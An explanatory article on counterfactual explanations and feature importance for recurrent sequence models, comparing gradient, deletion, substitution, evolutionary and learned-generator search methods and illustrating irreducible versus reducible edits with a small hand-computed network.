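# Local counterfactual explanations and global feature importance in sequence models

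## What do a counterfactual and a feature ranking say about a model that reads sequences?

A counterfactual explanation shows how one input to a machine learning model would have to change for the model to make a different prediction. A global feature importance ranking orders the model's features by how much its predictions depend on each one across a dataset. Researchers and auditors use both to find out what a trained model's predictions depend on, including models that read sequences such as hourly measurements from a hospital patient, payments on a bank account, or words in a review. The few readings that a counterfactual picks out for one patient may differ from those the model relies on in general, though the two are easy to confuse.

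Accuracy alone does not reveal what a model relies on. An image classifier that recognises cars by the highway behind them does well on test data as long as cars and highways appear together, but can fail badly once they do not (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*). For sequence data, *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) explained the predictions of a recurrent model that flags bank account takeovers. The client's age weighed heavily in those predictions, and a bias audit later confirmed that the model raised false alarms more often for older clients.

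### From a sequence to a prediction

A recurrent network takes in a sequence one step at a time. After each step it holds a vector of numbers, the hidden state, which it carries forward to the next. Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan (2015), in *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning*, write the update of a simple recurrent network in this form:

h_t = σ(W_x·x_t + W_h·h_(t-1) + c)

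Here x_t is the input at step t, and h_(t-1) is the hidden state from the previous step. W_x and W_h are matrices of weights that the network learns in training, c is a vector of constants, and σ is a function that squeezes each number into a fixed range. The weights are the same at every step, so we can unfold the network into an ordinary deep network with one layer per time step. If the task needs one answer for the whole sequence, a last function can turn the final hidden state into that answer, as *Gated Graph Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes.

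An early input affects the output only through the chain of hidden states that follow it. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a network with one hidden unit. If the weight from that unit back to itself is below one, the first input's contribution to the final output shrinks exponentially with the number of steps between them.

The LSTM (long short-term memory), the best-known recurrent network, counteracts this fading with a second vector, a memory s_t:

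s_t = f_t ⊙ s_(t-1) + i_t ⊙ g_t

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element, and g_t is the candidate new content at step t. The gates f_t and i_t, whose values lie between zero and one, set how much old content stays and how much new content enters. The network computes both gates from the current input and the previous hidden state, so the influence of a reading at hour 3 depends on the readings at hour 4 and after. The same value can therefore matter a great deal in one patient's sequence and hardly at all in another's.

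Some newer recurrent models drop the squeezing function from the state update. *An Uncertainty Principle for Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (François, Orvieto and Bach, 2025) describes how these linear recurrences have returned to language modelling alongside transformers. Transformers, the dominant sequence models, compare every position with every other instead of carrying a state. With fixed weights and a starting state of zero, the state of a linear recurrence is exactly a weighted sum of past inputs.

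A recurrent model's prediction depends on earlier inputs, through the hidden state, as well as on the latest one. In the fraud model of Bento and colleagues, which uses a GRU (a recurrent network similar to the LSTM), the most recent event accounted on average for only 41% of the score in flagged sequences. An explainer that varies only the latest event would miss the contribution of earlier events.

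### What counts as a feature

The obvious unit in a table is the column, but anyone explaining a sequence model has to choose the unit. For example, recording five of a patient's measurements every hour for 48 hours gives 240 numbers. The unit could be a channel, which is one measurement, such as heart rate, over all 48 hours. It could also be an entry, which is the value of one channel at one time step, or a window, which is a stretch of consecutive steps within a channel. In a text, each token (a word or a piece of one) is an entry, and there are no real channels.

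Flattening the patient's record into a table with 240 columns ignores time. In *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, Sood and Craven (2021) object that this approach discards the correlations within each series, so they perturb windows and whole channels as blocks. Perturbing blocks instead of single columns can change the answer, since a model that averages heart rate over a day will barely react to a change in one hour but may react strongly to a change in the whole day.

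In *What-If Explanations Over Time*, a survey of counterfactual methods for time-series classifiers, Schlegel and Seidl (2026) note that changing one time step may require changing others to keep the series realistic. If the series has several channels, one must also decide whether to edit them separately or together.

### The counterfactual as an optimisation problem

The usual definition comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They had in mind people on the receiving end of automated decisions, such as a loan applicant who earns £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. To find such a statement they hold the trained model f fixed and search for an edited input x′ that minimises

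λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is a prediction loss, which falls as the model's output approaches the desired output y′. The second is the distance between the edited input and the original x. λ sets the balance between them, and the search raises it until the output is close enough to y′. For a classifier, the first term becomes a penalty for staying in the old class. The 2026 survey by Schlegel and Seidl still frames the problem this way. Any edit that flips the prediction is valid.

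What it is looking for depends on d. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

which adds up the sizes of the changes after dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely that feature varies in the data. A change of ten points then costs little in a feature that ranges widely and a lot in one that barely moves.

The choice of distance affects how many features a counterfactual changes. Suppose a model's score is 2u + v and must rise by 5. If the distance is the sum of squared changes, the smallest edit raises u by 2 and v by 1, because squaring penalizes one large change more than two moderate ones. If the distance is the sum of absolute changes, the smallest edit raises u alone, by 2.5. Minimizing the sum of absolute changes therefore tends to leave most features untouched, which is why Wachter and colleagues chose that distance.

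Minimizing the summed size of the changes can lead to a different edit than minimizing the number of changed features. Suppose u can rise by at most 2, for example because the search keeps every value within the range of the training data. The edit with the smallest summed size now raises u by 2 and v by 1, for a total of 3. Raising v alone by 5 would also work, and it changes one feature instead of two. Minimizing the number of changed features favors this second edit, however extreme the single change is, while minimizing summed size favors the first because an extra changed feature is acceptable whenever it reduces the total.

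Wachter and colleagues showed how the choice of distance changes a counterfactual, using a small feed-forward network that takes a fixed row of values rather than a sequence. The network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and an admission test score. For one student with a grade-point average of 3.7, a test score of 48 and an above-average prediction, they searched for an edit that would lower the prediction to the average. Using squared changes scaled to each feature's spread, the search lowered the grade-point average to 3.5 and the test score to 33.1. Using a weighted sum of absolute changes, it lowered only the test score, to 32.4. Using squared changes without scaling, it produced a grade-point average of −1.6.

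The counterfactual objective doesn't rule out impossible edits, such as giving a student a negative grade-point average. Such an edit produces an off-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to it may reveal little about the model's normal use. Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*, use realism to distinguish a counterfactual from an adversarial attack, which is an imperceptible change designed to fool a model. To produce realistic counterfactuals, a method has to add a constraint, and for sequences the constraint has to cover the relations between time steps as well as the range of each value.

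### One instance or a whole dataset

Linardatos, Papastefanopoulos and Kotsiantis (2020), in *Explainable AI*, call an explanation local if it concerns a specific instance, as a counterfactual does, and global if it concerns the whole model. *Bayesian Importance of Features (BIF)* (2020) calls an importance method global if it gives one list of scores for the dataset and local if it gives a separate list for each instance.

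Permutation importance is a popular global measure that Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, a kind of tabular model. A feature's importance is the average rise in the trained model's error when that feature is shuffled among the instances in a dataset. For example, each patient receives another patient's heart rate while everything else stays in place. Sood and Craven extend this to sequence models by swapping a whole channel, or a window of it, between instances.

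The model stays the same throughout, whereas some analysts retrain it without the feature and compare the two models' errors. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) points out that this comparison does not measure how much either model relies on the feature. For example, a hospital model might rely heavily on heart rate, but a model retrained without heart rate might do just as well using blood pressure.

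The word "local" refers to the scope of an explanation, but it can be confused with the size of the perturbation behind it. A gradient is both small and local because it measures how the output responds to tiny changes around one input. But the law student's test score had to fall by about a third, and the resulting explanation still covered only one student. Bento and colleagues go further and replace an entire channel of a sequence with its average value in the training data, again to explain a single prediction. A small perturbation can also produce a global score. Shuffling one time step of one channel changes only one entry per instance, but the resulting score covers the whole dataset. So if a counterfactual and a permutation ranking disagree, the small size of the edit is only one possible reason.

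Counterfactuals also differ from feature rankings in that they concern changes in the model's output rather than in its performance. The objective of Wachter and colleagues uses the model's output and a desired output but no true label, so it does not depend on whether the original prediction was right. Permutation importance does depend on the true labels. This fits the view in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) that the important features are those whose absence makes the model perform worse.

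Sood and Craven built synthetic sequence models whose outputs depend slightly on features unrelated to the target. Perturbing one of these features changes the output but has no consistent effect on the error, so the feature is unimportant by their definition. The extreme case is a classifier that copies a channel of random zeros and ones. Changing that channel flips every prediction, but its permutation importance is zero because shuffling it corrects as many predictions as it makes wrong, on average.

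### A network small enough to compute by hand

A recurrent network with a single number as its hidden state makes it possible to check such claims with pencil and paper. It has two channels, a and b, and three time steps, and every entry is 0 or 1. The update is

h_t = 0.5·h_(t-1) + 2·a_t + b_t, with h_0 = 0

and the network predicts class 1 if h_3 is at least 2.5, and class 0 otherwise. This is the general update with a recurrent weight of 0.5, input weights of 2 and 1, no constants and no squeezing function. Substituting each step into the next gives

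h_1 = 2a_1 + b_1

h_2 = 2a_2 + b_2 + a_1 + 0.5b_1

h_3 = 2a_3 + a_2 + 0.5a_1 + b_3 + 0.5b_2 + 0.25b_1

The last line is the weighted sum of past inputs that François and colleagues derive for linear recurrences in general. Each step back in time halves an entry's weight, and at any step a has twice the weight of b. The entry b_3 therefore has the same weight as a_2 and twice the weight of a_1, so the order of importance depends on whether one ranks channels or entries, even in a model that fits on one line. Every possible change has size one, so counting the changes gives the same result as adding up their unweighted sizes.

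For the input a = (0, 0, 1), b = (1, 1, 1), the hidden states are h_1 = 1, h_2 = 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and h_3 = 0.75 + 2 + 1 = 3.75, and the network predicts class 1. The single active entry of a contributes 2 of the 3.75, and the three entries of b together contribute 1.75. An LSTM's hidden state can't be divided among the inputs with fixed weights in this way, because the gates change the weights from one sequence to the next. We can use the small network to prove that two rankings may differ, but we need experiments to find out how often they do in trained networks.

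Wachter and colleagues noticed, on their tabular model, that a feature changed in a counterfactual is evidence that the prediction depends on it, but an unchanged feature is not evidence that it is irrelevant. Some of their counterfactuals for Black students changed the student's race, while those for white students did not, even though the same network scored both groups. They expected large-scale statistical analysis to be better at uncovering systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions. Inference is harder with a recurrent network, because any one edit can leave hundreds of entries unchanged and an entry's influence varies with the rest of the sequence. If an analyst collects counterfactuals for thousands of sequences anyway and records what changed in each, can they learn from that list what the network depends on?

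## How are small edits that flip a recurrent network's prediction found?

The edits a search finds depend on the search method as well as the network, because every method fixes in advance which parts of a sequence it may change. Methods also differ in what they minimise, when they stop and how much access to the model they need. Schlegel and Seidl sort the methods for time series into six families, but researchers have tried only some of them on recurrent networks. Much of the evidence comes from convolutional networks, which slide short filters along a series and carry no hidden state, or from models that ignore word order.

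### Gradient descent on the input

The objective of Wachter and colleagues suggests a direct search. It treats the entries of the sequence as the numbers to adjust. In each round it computes how the objective L would respond to a tiny change in each entry, then moves all entries a short way in the direction that lowers L:

x′ ← x′ − η·∂L/∂x′

Here η is the step size. The search edits individual entries and can change all of them at once. It needs the model's gradients, so it does not work on a model that returns only labels. Wachter and colleagues stop once the output is close enough to the desired one. Kostrzewa, Galus and Zięba (2026), in *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations*, instead run a fixed number of rounds and accept that an occasional edit will fail to flip the prediction.

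Kinjo (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables*, applied gradient descent to forecasting models, including an LSTM and a GRU. A forecast has no class to flip, so the search pulls it towards a chosen target by minimising

Σ_t w_t·(x̄_t − x̂_t)² + λ·d(z̃, z)

where x̂_t is the forecast for step t, x̄_t is the target, w_t is the weight on that step, and d is the distance between the edited input channels z̃ and the original ones z. Only the last q time steps may change. Kinjo gives practical reasons for this limit: a longer stretch accumulates forecasting errors and enlarges the search, and a manager can do more with advice about the past three months than about the past ten years.

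In one of Kinjo's simulations, each value of the series carries over 0.6 of the previous one. Averaged over 196 end points, the search changed the more influential channel by 1.72 at the latest step, 1.00 one step earlier and 0.58 two steps earlier. The best-fitting model was a linear autoregression, not a recurrent network. The edits shrink roughly in line with its weights because, with a squared distance, an entry with 60% of another's influence receives about 60% of its change. The LSTM fitted a nonlinear simulation best, and the GRU fitted a real dataset of monthly web searches best. But Kinjo's models read at most three past steps at a time, so these tests provide little evidence about gradients that have to travel back through a hundred steps.

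### Why early entries can drop out of a gradient search

To find how the output S after the last step T responds to an early input x_t, the chain rule multiplies one factor for every step in between:

∂S/∂x_t = ∂S/∂h_T · ∂h_T/∂h_(T-1) · … · ∂h_(t+1)/∂h_t · ∂h_t/∂x_t

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out these factors for an LSTM. The terms that contain weight matrices die out over many steps if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is below one. What remains of each factor is approximately

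∂h_t/∂h_(t-1) ≈ o_t ⊙ (1 − tanh²(s_t)) ⊙ f_t

where s_t and f_t are the LSTM's memory and its gate on old content, as before, and o_t is a further gate that sets how much of the memory reaches the hidden state. All three terms lie between zero and one, so the product shrinks with every step. If each factor equals 0.9, an entry 40 steps before the end keeps about 1.5% of its gradient. Values closer to one slow the loss, so its speed depends on what the network has learned.

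Ismail and colleagues tested the effect on synthetic sequences with 100 channels and 100 time steps. Each sequence was random noise except for a block of entries, which they raised in one class and lowered in the other. They then compared the block with the LSTM's saliency map, which shows the size of the gradient at each entry. When the block was between steps 30 and 70, the LSTM classified 98.6% of sequences correctly, but the overlap between its saliency map and the block was 0.000. When the block was in the first 30 steps, the overlap was also zero, but the LSTM had barely learned the task (53.4% accuracy), so that result is not evidence about whether gradients can find what a network uses.

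In their brain-scan experiment, which is closer to practice, an LSTM had to recognise which task a person was performing from a recording that ended with a rest period. Models that saw only the rest period did no better than chance, but more than 70% of the entries with the largest gradients came from that period. Removing the top tenth of entries by the LSTM's own gradients lowered its accuracy by 2%. Removing the top tenth by the gradients of a modified LSTM, whose attention mechanism gives gradients a direct path to early inputs, lowered the original LSTM's accuracy by 6%. The original LSTM therefore used entries that ranked low by its own gradients.

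Ismail and colleagues studied saliency maps and did not search for counterfactuals. Extending their findings to counterfactuals is an inference, but a small one, because the search moves each entry in proportion to the same kind of gradient. An early entry with a tiny gradient hardly moves, so the search is likely to reach the other class through late entries even when an early change would also have worked. But a gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. Replacing an early reading entirely may still flip the prediction, and methods that delete or replace parts of the input can find such edits.

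### Deleting words until the label changes

In text, the simplest discrete edit is to delete words. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, define the goal as finding the smallest set D of words whose removal from a text e changes the label:

minimise |D| subject to label(e − D) ≠ label(e)

An exact search has to try the possible sets of words to edit. A review of 120 words, the average length in the data, has more than 10^36 such sets, so practical methods don't try them all.

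SEDC, which Martens and Provost proposed in 2014, is a best-first search. It removes each word on its own and records the model's score. If no single removal flips the label, it takes the set whose removal lowered the score most, tries adding each remaining word to it, and repeats until the label changes. In the small network from the previous section, h_3 is 5.25 when all six entries are 1, and no single deletion brings it below the threshold of 2.5. Deleting a_3 comes closest, at 3.25, so the search continues from there. Deleting a_2 or b_3 as well gives 2.25 and flips the prediction.

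Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, compared SEDC with two variants that fix the order of removal in advance. LIME-C creates 5,000 copies of the text with random words missing and uses the model to score each one. It then fits a linear model that predicts the score from the words present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Finally, it removes words in order of their coefficients, largest first, until the label changes. SHAP-C does the same but samples and weights the copies differently, so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of dividing a prediction among features. All three methods need only the model's scores. Ramon and colleagues stopped each search after five minutes or 30 removed features, and also limited SEDC to 50 rounds.

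The 13 datasets covered texts and records of behaviour such as films watched or pages liked. For the nonlinear models, SEDC found an explanation for 89% of instances on average, LIME-C for 93% and SHAP-C for 91%. On Facebook data, SEDC found one for only 70%, against 94% for LIME-C. For some instances, no single removal changed the score, so SEDC had to continue from a random feature, and a few bad choices used up its 50 rounds. LIME-C avoids this problem because its random copies lack many features at once. SEDC was usually faster, with a median time below one second on every dataset.

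The models in this comparison were logistic regressions, feed-forward networks and support vector machines that took word counts, not sequences, as input. Deleting a word from a table of word counts sets one number to zero and leaves the others unchanged. In a recurrent network, it moves every later word one step earlier and changes every later hidden state. Deletion also has no obvious counterpart for measurements. Setting a heart rate to zero does not mark the reading as missing, and it gives the network an off-distribution input if the training data contained no such values.

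Li, Monroe and Jurafsky applied deletion to a recurrent network by training a second model, a policy, to go through a hotel review word by word and decide which words to remove. The policy uses the classifier's internal representation of each word, so it needs more access to the classifier than SEDC does. Its reward is 1/|D| if the label changes, where D is the set of removed words, and zero otherwise, minus a penalty each time it switches between keeping and removing within a sentence. The penalty favours whole phrases, so the policy no longer aims strictly for the fewest words. Once trained, the policy processes each new review in one pass, without a search.

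They trained one policy for a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions, and another for a memory network, which uses attention over words and sentences. The LSTM's policy had to erase more words and sometimes removed passages about a different aspect of the hotel. They took this as a sign that the memory network was the better model, but they show only sample reviews. The LSTM was also a weak classifier, choosing the correct room rating out of five in 29.8% of cases, compared with 39.4% for the memory network. Its long deletions may therefore reflect a poor model as much as a difficult search.

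### Borrowing values from a real sequence

For measurements, a method can replace values with those from another recording instead of deleting them. CoMTE replaces whole channels, looking for the smallest number it can take from a training instance to change the prediction. Replacing whole channels instead of individual entries makes the search much easier. The hospital record from the previous section, with five channels and 48 hourly readings in each, has only 31 possible sets of channels to replace but about 10^72 possible sets of entries.

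Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, ran CoMTE on an LSTM that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The team had trained the model, which takes 55 input channels, on 284,302 admissions. For each of five synthetic high-risk patients, CoMTE searched for the fewest channels it could replace with values from a random sample of 100 training instances to bring the predicted risk below the 95th percentile. The edits replaced three to five channels each. One replaced heart rate, respiratory rate, systolic blood pressure and delivered oxygen. This shows that CoMTE can work on a recurrent network of realistic size, but five cases are too few to estimate how often it would succeed.

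Kostrzewa and colleagues describe CoMTE as replacing individual time points, but in the hospital study it replaced whole channels. Each replacement is a real recording with its course over time intact. The combination may still be unrealistic, because it pairs one patient's heart rate with another's blood pressure.

Native Guide edits a time series by replacing contiguous segments of it. It copies the replacements from the series' nearest unlike neighbour, which is the closest training series with a different class. Weights taken from the classifier indicate which segment matters most. These weights often come from class activation maps, which were developed for convolutional networks, so a recurrent network needs another source. If that source is the network's gradients, the fading described above can bias the choice towards late segments. The edited series can also jump where a copied segment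 begins or ends, because the copied values come from a different series.

### Evolving a population of edits

Evolutionary methods start with a population of edited copies of the input, score them, discard the worse ones, and produce new candidates by combining the remaining ones and changing them at random. They repeat this for many generations. They use only the model's predictions, so vanishing gradients do not affect them.

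TSEvo applies this approach to time series with one or more channels. Sub-SpaCE edits contiguous stretches of a single channel, and Multi-SpaCE extends this to several channels. Sub-SpaCE balances four aims: flipping the prediction, changing few entries, keeping the changes together, and producing a series that an autoencoder can reproduce well. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. It rebuilds inputs like its training data accurately and unusual ones poorly, so its error roughly measures how realistic the edited series is.

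These aims conflict. A multi-objective search can keep every candidate that no other candidate beats on all counts, instead of combining the aims with fixed weights. For example, it can keep both an edit that changes three entries and one that changes ten if the longer edit looks more realistic. The analyst gets a set of counterfactuals for one sequence, and the features in the explanation depend on which one they pick. The method needs only predictions, so it can be applied to an LSTM, but this does not show that it finds short edits there within a reasonable number of generations.

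### Training a generator once

Gradient, substitution and evolutionary searches start over for every sequence. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to produce counterfactuals directly. An autoencoder first compresses the series x into a code z of 8 to 64 numbers. A second network, the actor, receives z, the current class and the desired class, and outputs a new code. The decoder turns the new code into a full series, and the classifier labels it. The reward is 1 if the label matches the desired class and 0 otherwise.

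A reward that is only ever 0 or 1 gives the actor no gradient to follow. The method therefore trains a third network, the critic Q, to predict the reward from the code and the actor's output. The actor then minimises

−Q + λ_p·(0.5·‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂²)

so it seeks a high predicted reward while a penalty on absolute and squared changes keeps the result near the original. Because the gradient comes from the critic, the classifier only has to return labels, and no gradient has to pass back through it. After 50,000 training steps, the actor produces each counterfactual in a single pass.

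Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues tested the generator on 13 single-channel datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of time-series classification problems. On average, about 95% of its counterfactuals flipped the prediction, and the rate was roughly between 80% and 100% on every dataset. Several competing methods did better on some datasets but failed badly on others. Training the generator took longer than searching case by case for small test sets, but the generator was the fastest method overall on the largest one. The paper treats the classifier as a black box and does not name its architecture, so the results cannot count as evidence about recurrent networks.

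The generator also made larger total changes than methods that edit the series directly, although its largest change at any single time step was comparable to theirs. The decoder rebuilds the whole series from a short code and spreads the edit over many time steps. Even if the code were unchanged, the rebuilt series would differ slightly from the original. To usefully identify which entries the counterfactual changed, the analyst has to choose a threshold for what counts as a change, and the number of changed features depends on that threshold.

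### How much change realism costs

The edit with the smallest total change is often an unrealistic one. Kostrzewa and colleagues add a term to gradient search that pulls the edited series towards real examples of the target class. They compare series with dynamic time warping (DTW), which stretches or compresses time so that similar shapes line up even if one occurs later than the other. The DTW distance is the cost of the best alignment. Gradient descent has trouble with it because the best alignment can switch abruptly as the series changes. Soft-DTW replaces the minimum over the alignment costs a_1, …, a_n with the smooth function

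−γ·log(e^(−a_1/γ) + … + e^(−a_n/γ))

which approaches the true minimum as γ approaches zero. For two alignments with costs 2 and 5 and γ = 1, it gives 1.95.

The full objective is

L = L_prox + L_sparse + λ·(L_valid + L_DTW)

L_prox is the average squared change, and L_sparse is the average absolute change. L_valid is positive when the predicted probability of the target class is below a chosen level. L_DTW is the average soft-DTW distance to the k nearest series of the target class, with k = 10 in the main experiments.

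Kostrzewa and colleagues compared the soft-DTW method with M-CELS, which learns where to replace values with those of the nearest unlike neighbour. The comparison is clean on the Coffee dataset because every edit from both methods flipped the prediction. The soft-DTW edits were about 11 times as large in summed absolute change, but an outlier detector classified all of them as normal, compared with 64% of the M-CELS edits. They were also much closer to the target class in DTW distance, which is less surprising because the method minimises a version of that distance.

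The comparison is less clear on other datasets. On CBF, M-CELS made much smaller edits, but only 23% of them flipped the prediction, and the average size includes the failed edits. On Earthquakes, the soft-DTW edits were seven times as large as those of M-CELS and still lay further from the target class by DTW distance (0.775 against 0.288). This contradicts the paper's claim to the best DTW scores on all datasets, although only 17% of the M-CELS edits on Earthquakes flipped the prediction. All these results come from a convolutional network.

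The plausibility term, L_DTW, can obscure what a model depends on. It compares the edited series with real data and does not involve the classifier, so if the classes differ in a stretch that the model ignores, the term will still change that stretch. Kostrzewa and colleagues saw that their own method and both competitors modified parts of an electrocardiogram that may not have needed to change to flip the prediction. Finding out whether every change in an edit is necessary requires a separate check.

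### The unit decides what an explanation can name

| Method | Unit | What it minimises | When it stops | Needs from the model | Model in the tests above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search on forecasts | Entries in the last q steps | Distance from target forecast, size of change | End of the descent | Gradients | Linear model, LSTM, GRU |
| Soft-DTW search | All entries | Size of change, missed target, distance from real examples | Fixed number of rounds | Gradients | Convolutional network |
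| SEDC, LIME-C, SHAP-C | Words or items present | Number removed, approximately | Label flips or a limit is reached | Scores | Models without sequence order |
| Learned deletion policy | Words, preferably in phrases | Number removed, breaks between phrases | One pass | Labels and internal representations | Bidirectional LSTM, memory network |
| CoMTE | Whole channels | Number replaced | Prediction crosses a threshold | Predictions | LSTM, five cases |
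| Native Guide | Contiguous segments | Extent of replacement | Label flips | Predictions and feature weights | None described |
| TSEvo, Multi-SpaCE | Entries or segments | Several aims at once | End of the generations | Predictions | None described |
| Latent-space policy | Compressed code of the whole series | Missed target, size of change | One pass | Labels | Architecture not named |

The evidence on recurrent networks comes from a few short-window forecasts, a set of hotel reviews and five synthetic patients. None of the experiments is described as using a transformer.

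In the hospital study, the unit of editing limited what the explanation could show. Brown and colleagues also applied Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that scores every entry, to the same LSTM. In one example, this method highlighted the oxygen delivered to the patient 25.8 hours after admission. CoMTE could identify delivered oxygen as a relevant channel but not a particular hour, because it replaces all hours of a channel together. From the CoMTE explanation alone, a clinician could not tell whether the prediction depended on one late reading or the whole course.

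Restricting which channels may change also affects which edit is found. In Kinjo's dataset of web searches, the GRU forecasts searches for sake from searches for Japanese cuisine and for hot pot. With the same model and target forecast, the counterfactual search raised the cuisine channel steadily from the beginning when it could change only that channel, but started with cuisine low and hot pot high when it could change both.

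With substitution, the edit also depends on the donor series. In the small network, the input a = (0, 0, 1), b = (1, 1, 1) gives an h_3 of 3.75 and a prediction of class 1. One donor from class 0 is a = (0, 0, 0), b = (1, 1, 1). It differs from the input only in channel a, so only swapping a can flip the prediction. Another donor from class 0 is a = (0, 0, 1), b = (0, 0, 0). It differs only in channel b, and swapping b lowers h_3 to 2 and flips the prediction. Two analysts using these donors would report different channels for the same input and network, and both edits would be valid.

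Deletion can only remove features that are present in the input. In the same input, a_2 is already zero, so it can't appear in a deletion counterfactual, although it has the same weight in the network as b_3, which can. Because all the weights are positive, deleting entries can only lower h_3. No deletion can move an input from class 0 to class 1, so a collection of deletion counterfactuals from this network would cover only inputs predicted as class 1. Something similar may have happened with the Flickr data of Ramon and colleagues, where users had about three active features each. All three deletion methods explained the same 29% of the nonlinear model's predictions, which suggests that for most of the other users no deletion would have changed the prediction.

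## Does a flipping edit contain only the changes that were needed?

A counterfactual shows that its changes flip the prediction when made together, but not that each change was necessary. This matters to anyone using counterfactuals to learn what a model depends on, because needed and unneeded changes look the same in the finished edit.

An edit is valid if it flips the prediction. A valid edit is irreducible if no smaller part of it would flip the prediction, and it is a smallest edit if no other valid edit changes fewer entries. A smallest edit is always irreducible, but an irreducible edit may not be a smallest one, because a shorter valid edit may exist that changes different entries.

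Meulemeester, Mazzine Barbosa De Oliveira and Martens (2023), in *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, make irreducibility part of their definition of a counterfactual for tabular models. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (2023), which uses a formal language for events over time, adds minimality as a separate condition, so that a statement specifies no more changes than the outcome requires. These definitions do not ensure that a search returns only necessary changes, and most of the searches in the previous section guarantee only that the prediction flips. Deletion methods stop as soon as the label changes, without checking whether the earlier deletions were needed. Trained generators and gradient searches with a fixed number of rounds do not guarantee even a flip.

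### Three edits of one input

The small recurrent network from the first section shows all three grades. For the input a = (0, 0, 1), b = (1, 1, 1), h_3 is 3.75 and the network predicts class 1. An edit must bring h_3 below 2.5 to flip the prediction.

| Entries switched off | h_3 afterwards | Grade | Channel named |
|---|---|---|---|
| b_1, b_2, b_3 | 2.00 | Valid but reducible | b |
| b_2, b_3 | 2.25 | Irreducible | b |
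| a_3 | 1.75 | Smallest | a |

The edit of all three b entries contains an unneeded change, because h_3 stays below 2.5 when b_1 returns to its original value. The changes to b_2 and b_3 must then both stay, because restoring b_2 as well would raise h_3 to 2.75, and restoring b_3 instead would raise it to 3.25. This smaller edit is irreducible, yet switching off a_3 alone would also have brought h_3 below 2.5. An analyst who sees only the irreducible edit has no reason to suspect that channel a matters, although a_3, its only active entry, contributes more to h_3 than b_2 and b_3 together.

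There are 63 ways to change one or more of the six entries. Of these, 28 flip the prediction, but only the last two in the table are irreducible. A search that stops at the first valid edit is therefore likely to return one with at least one unnecessary change, unless it tries short edits first.

The grades depend on the unit of editing. Switching off b_1, b_2 and b_3 is reducible as an edit of entries, but as an edit of channels it is a single change and can't be any smaller. An input can also have several smallest edits. For the input of six ones in the previous section, one is deleting a_2 and a_3, which changes one channel, and another is deleting a_3 and b_3, which changes both.

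### Where the unneeded changes come from

One cause is the order in which a search makes its changes. Suppose a method works through the same input from the earliest step to the latest, trying b before a at each step. It switches off b_1, b_2 and b_3, which lowers h_3 to 3.5, 3.0 and finally 2.0. It stops there, with the reducible edit.

SEDC orders its deletions more carefully, starting with whichever lowers the score most. In the small network this always gives a smallest edit, because each entry contributes a fixed amount to h_3. When entries interact, the search can miss the smallest edit. Suppose three readings p, q and r all equal 1, the model's score is p + 3·max(q, r), and the model raises an alarm if the score is at least 2. The score starts at 4. Deleting p lowers it to 3, while deleting only q or only r changes nothing, because the other still supplies the maximum. The search therefore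 deletes p first, then has to delete q and r as well. It reports three changes, although deleting only q and r would have lowered the score to 1 and stopped the alarm. Such redundancy is plausible in a patient's record, where a high heart rate at one hour often comes with a high heart rate at the next.

Because features interact, the effect of a change also depends on which changes were made before it. Meulemeester and colleagues describe a model that rejects a credit card application with a score of 0.2. Raising both the applicant's salary and age lifts the score to 0.95, but raising the age has a large effect only after the salary has been raised.

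A search can also get stuck in a local optimum, a solution that no small step improves. In the small network, switching off b_2 and b_3 is a local optimum for any search that adds or removes one change at a time. Removing either change undoes the flip, and adding another makes the edit longer. The smallest edit switches off only a_3, but to reach it the search would have to make that third change before restoring b_2 and b_3. Gradient descent has the same problem with continuous values, since it moves downhill from its starting point and may stop far from the shortest edit.

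The weight on the distance term matters too. In the objective of Wachter and colleagues, a larger λ puts more weight on reaching the desired output and so, in relative terms, less on staying close to the original. Suppose the model's score is u + 0.8v, both features start at 0, u can't exceed 0.6, and a score of 0.5 is enough to flip the prediction. If the desired output is 1, the search minimises

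λ·(u + 0.8v − 1)² + |u| + |v|

With λ = 1, the minimum is at u = 0.5 and v = 0. With λ = 5, it is at u = 0.6 and v ≈ 0.34, with a score of about 0.88. The larger λ adds v to the edit only because the objective still rewards a higher score after the prediction has flipped.

Copying values from a single donor series can also rule out the smallest edit. One donor in the previous section differs from the input only in channel b, so copying from it cannot change a_3, and the shortest edit it allows is to copy b_2 and b_3. A method that copies whole channels also copies b_1. Trying many donors can uncover shorter edits.

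### Small changes at every time step

Some methods change every entry of a sequence slightly. Penalising the sum of absolute changes does not rule this out, because a hundred changes of 0.01 add the same penalty as one change of 1. *Generating Sparse Counterfactual Explanations For Multivariate Time Series* (Lang, Ilg and colleagues, 2022) compared four methods on this point. Its own method, SPARCE, trains an LSTM to produce a change for every entry and adds these changes to the original series. SPARCE penalises the total size of the changes, their number, and jumps between changes at neighbouring steps. A second LSTM is trained to distinguish edited series from real ones, which pushes the first towards realistic results.

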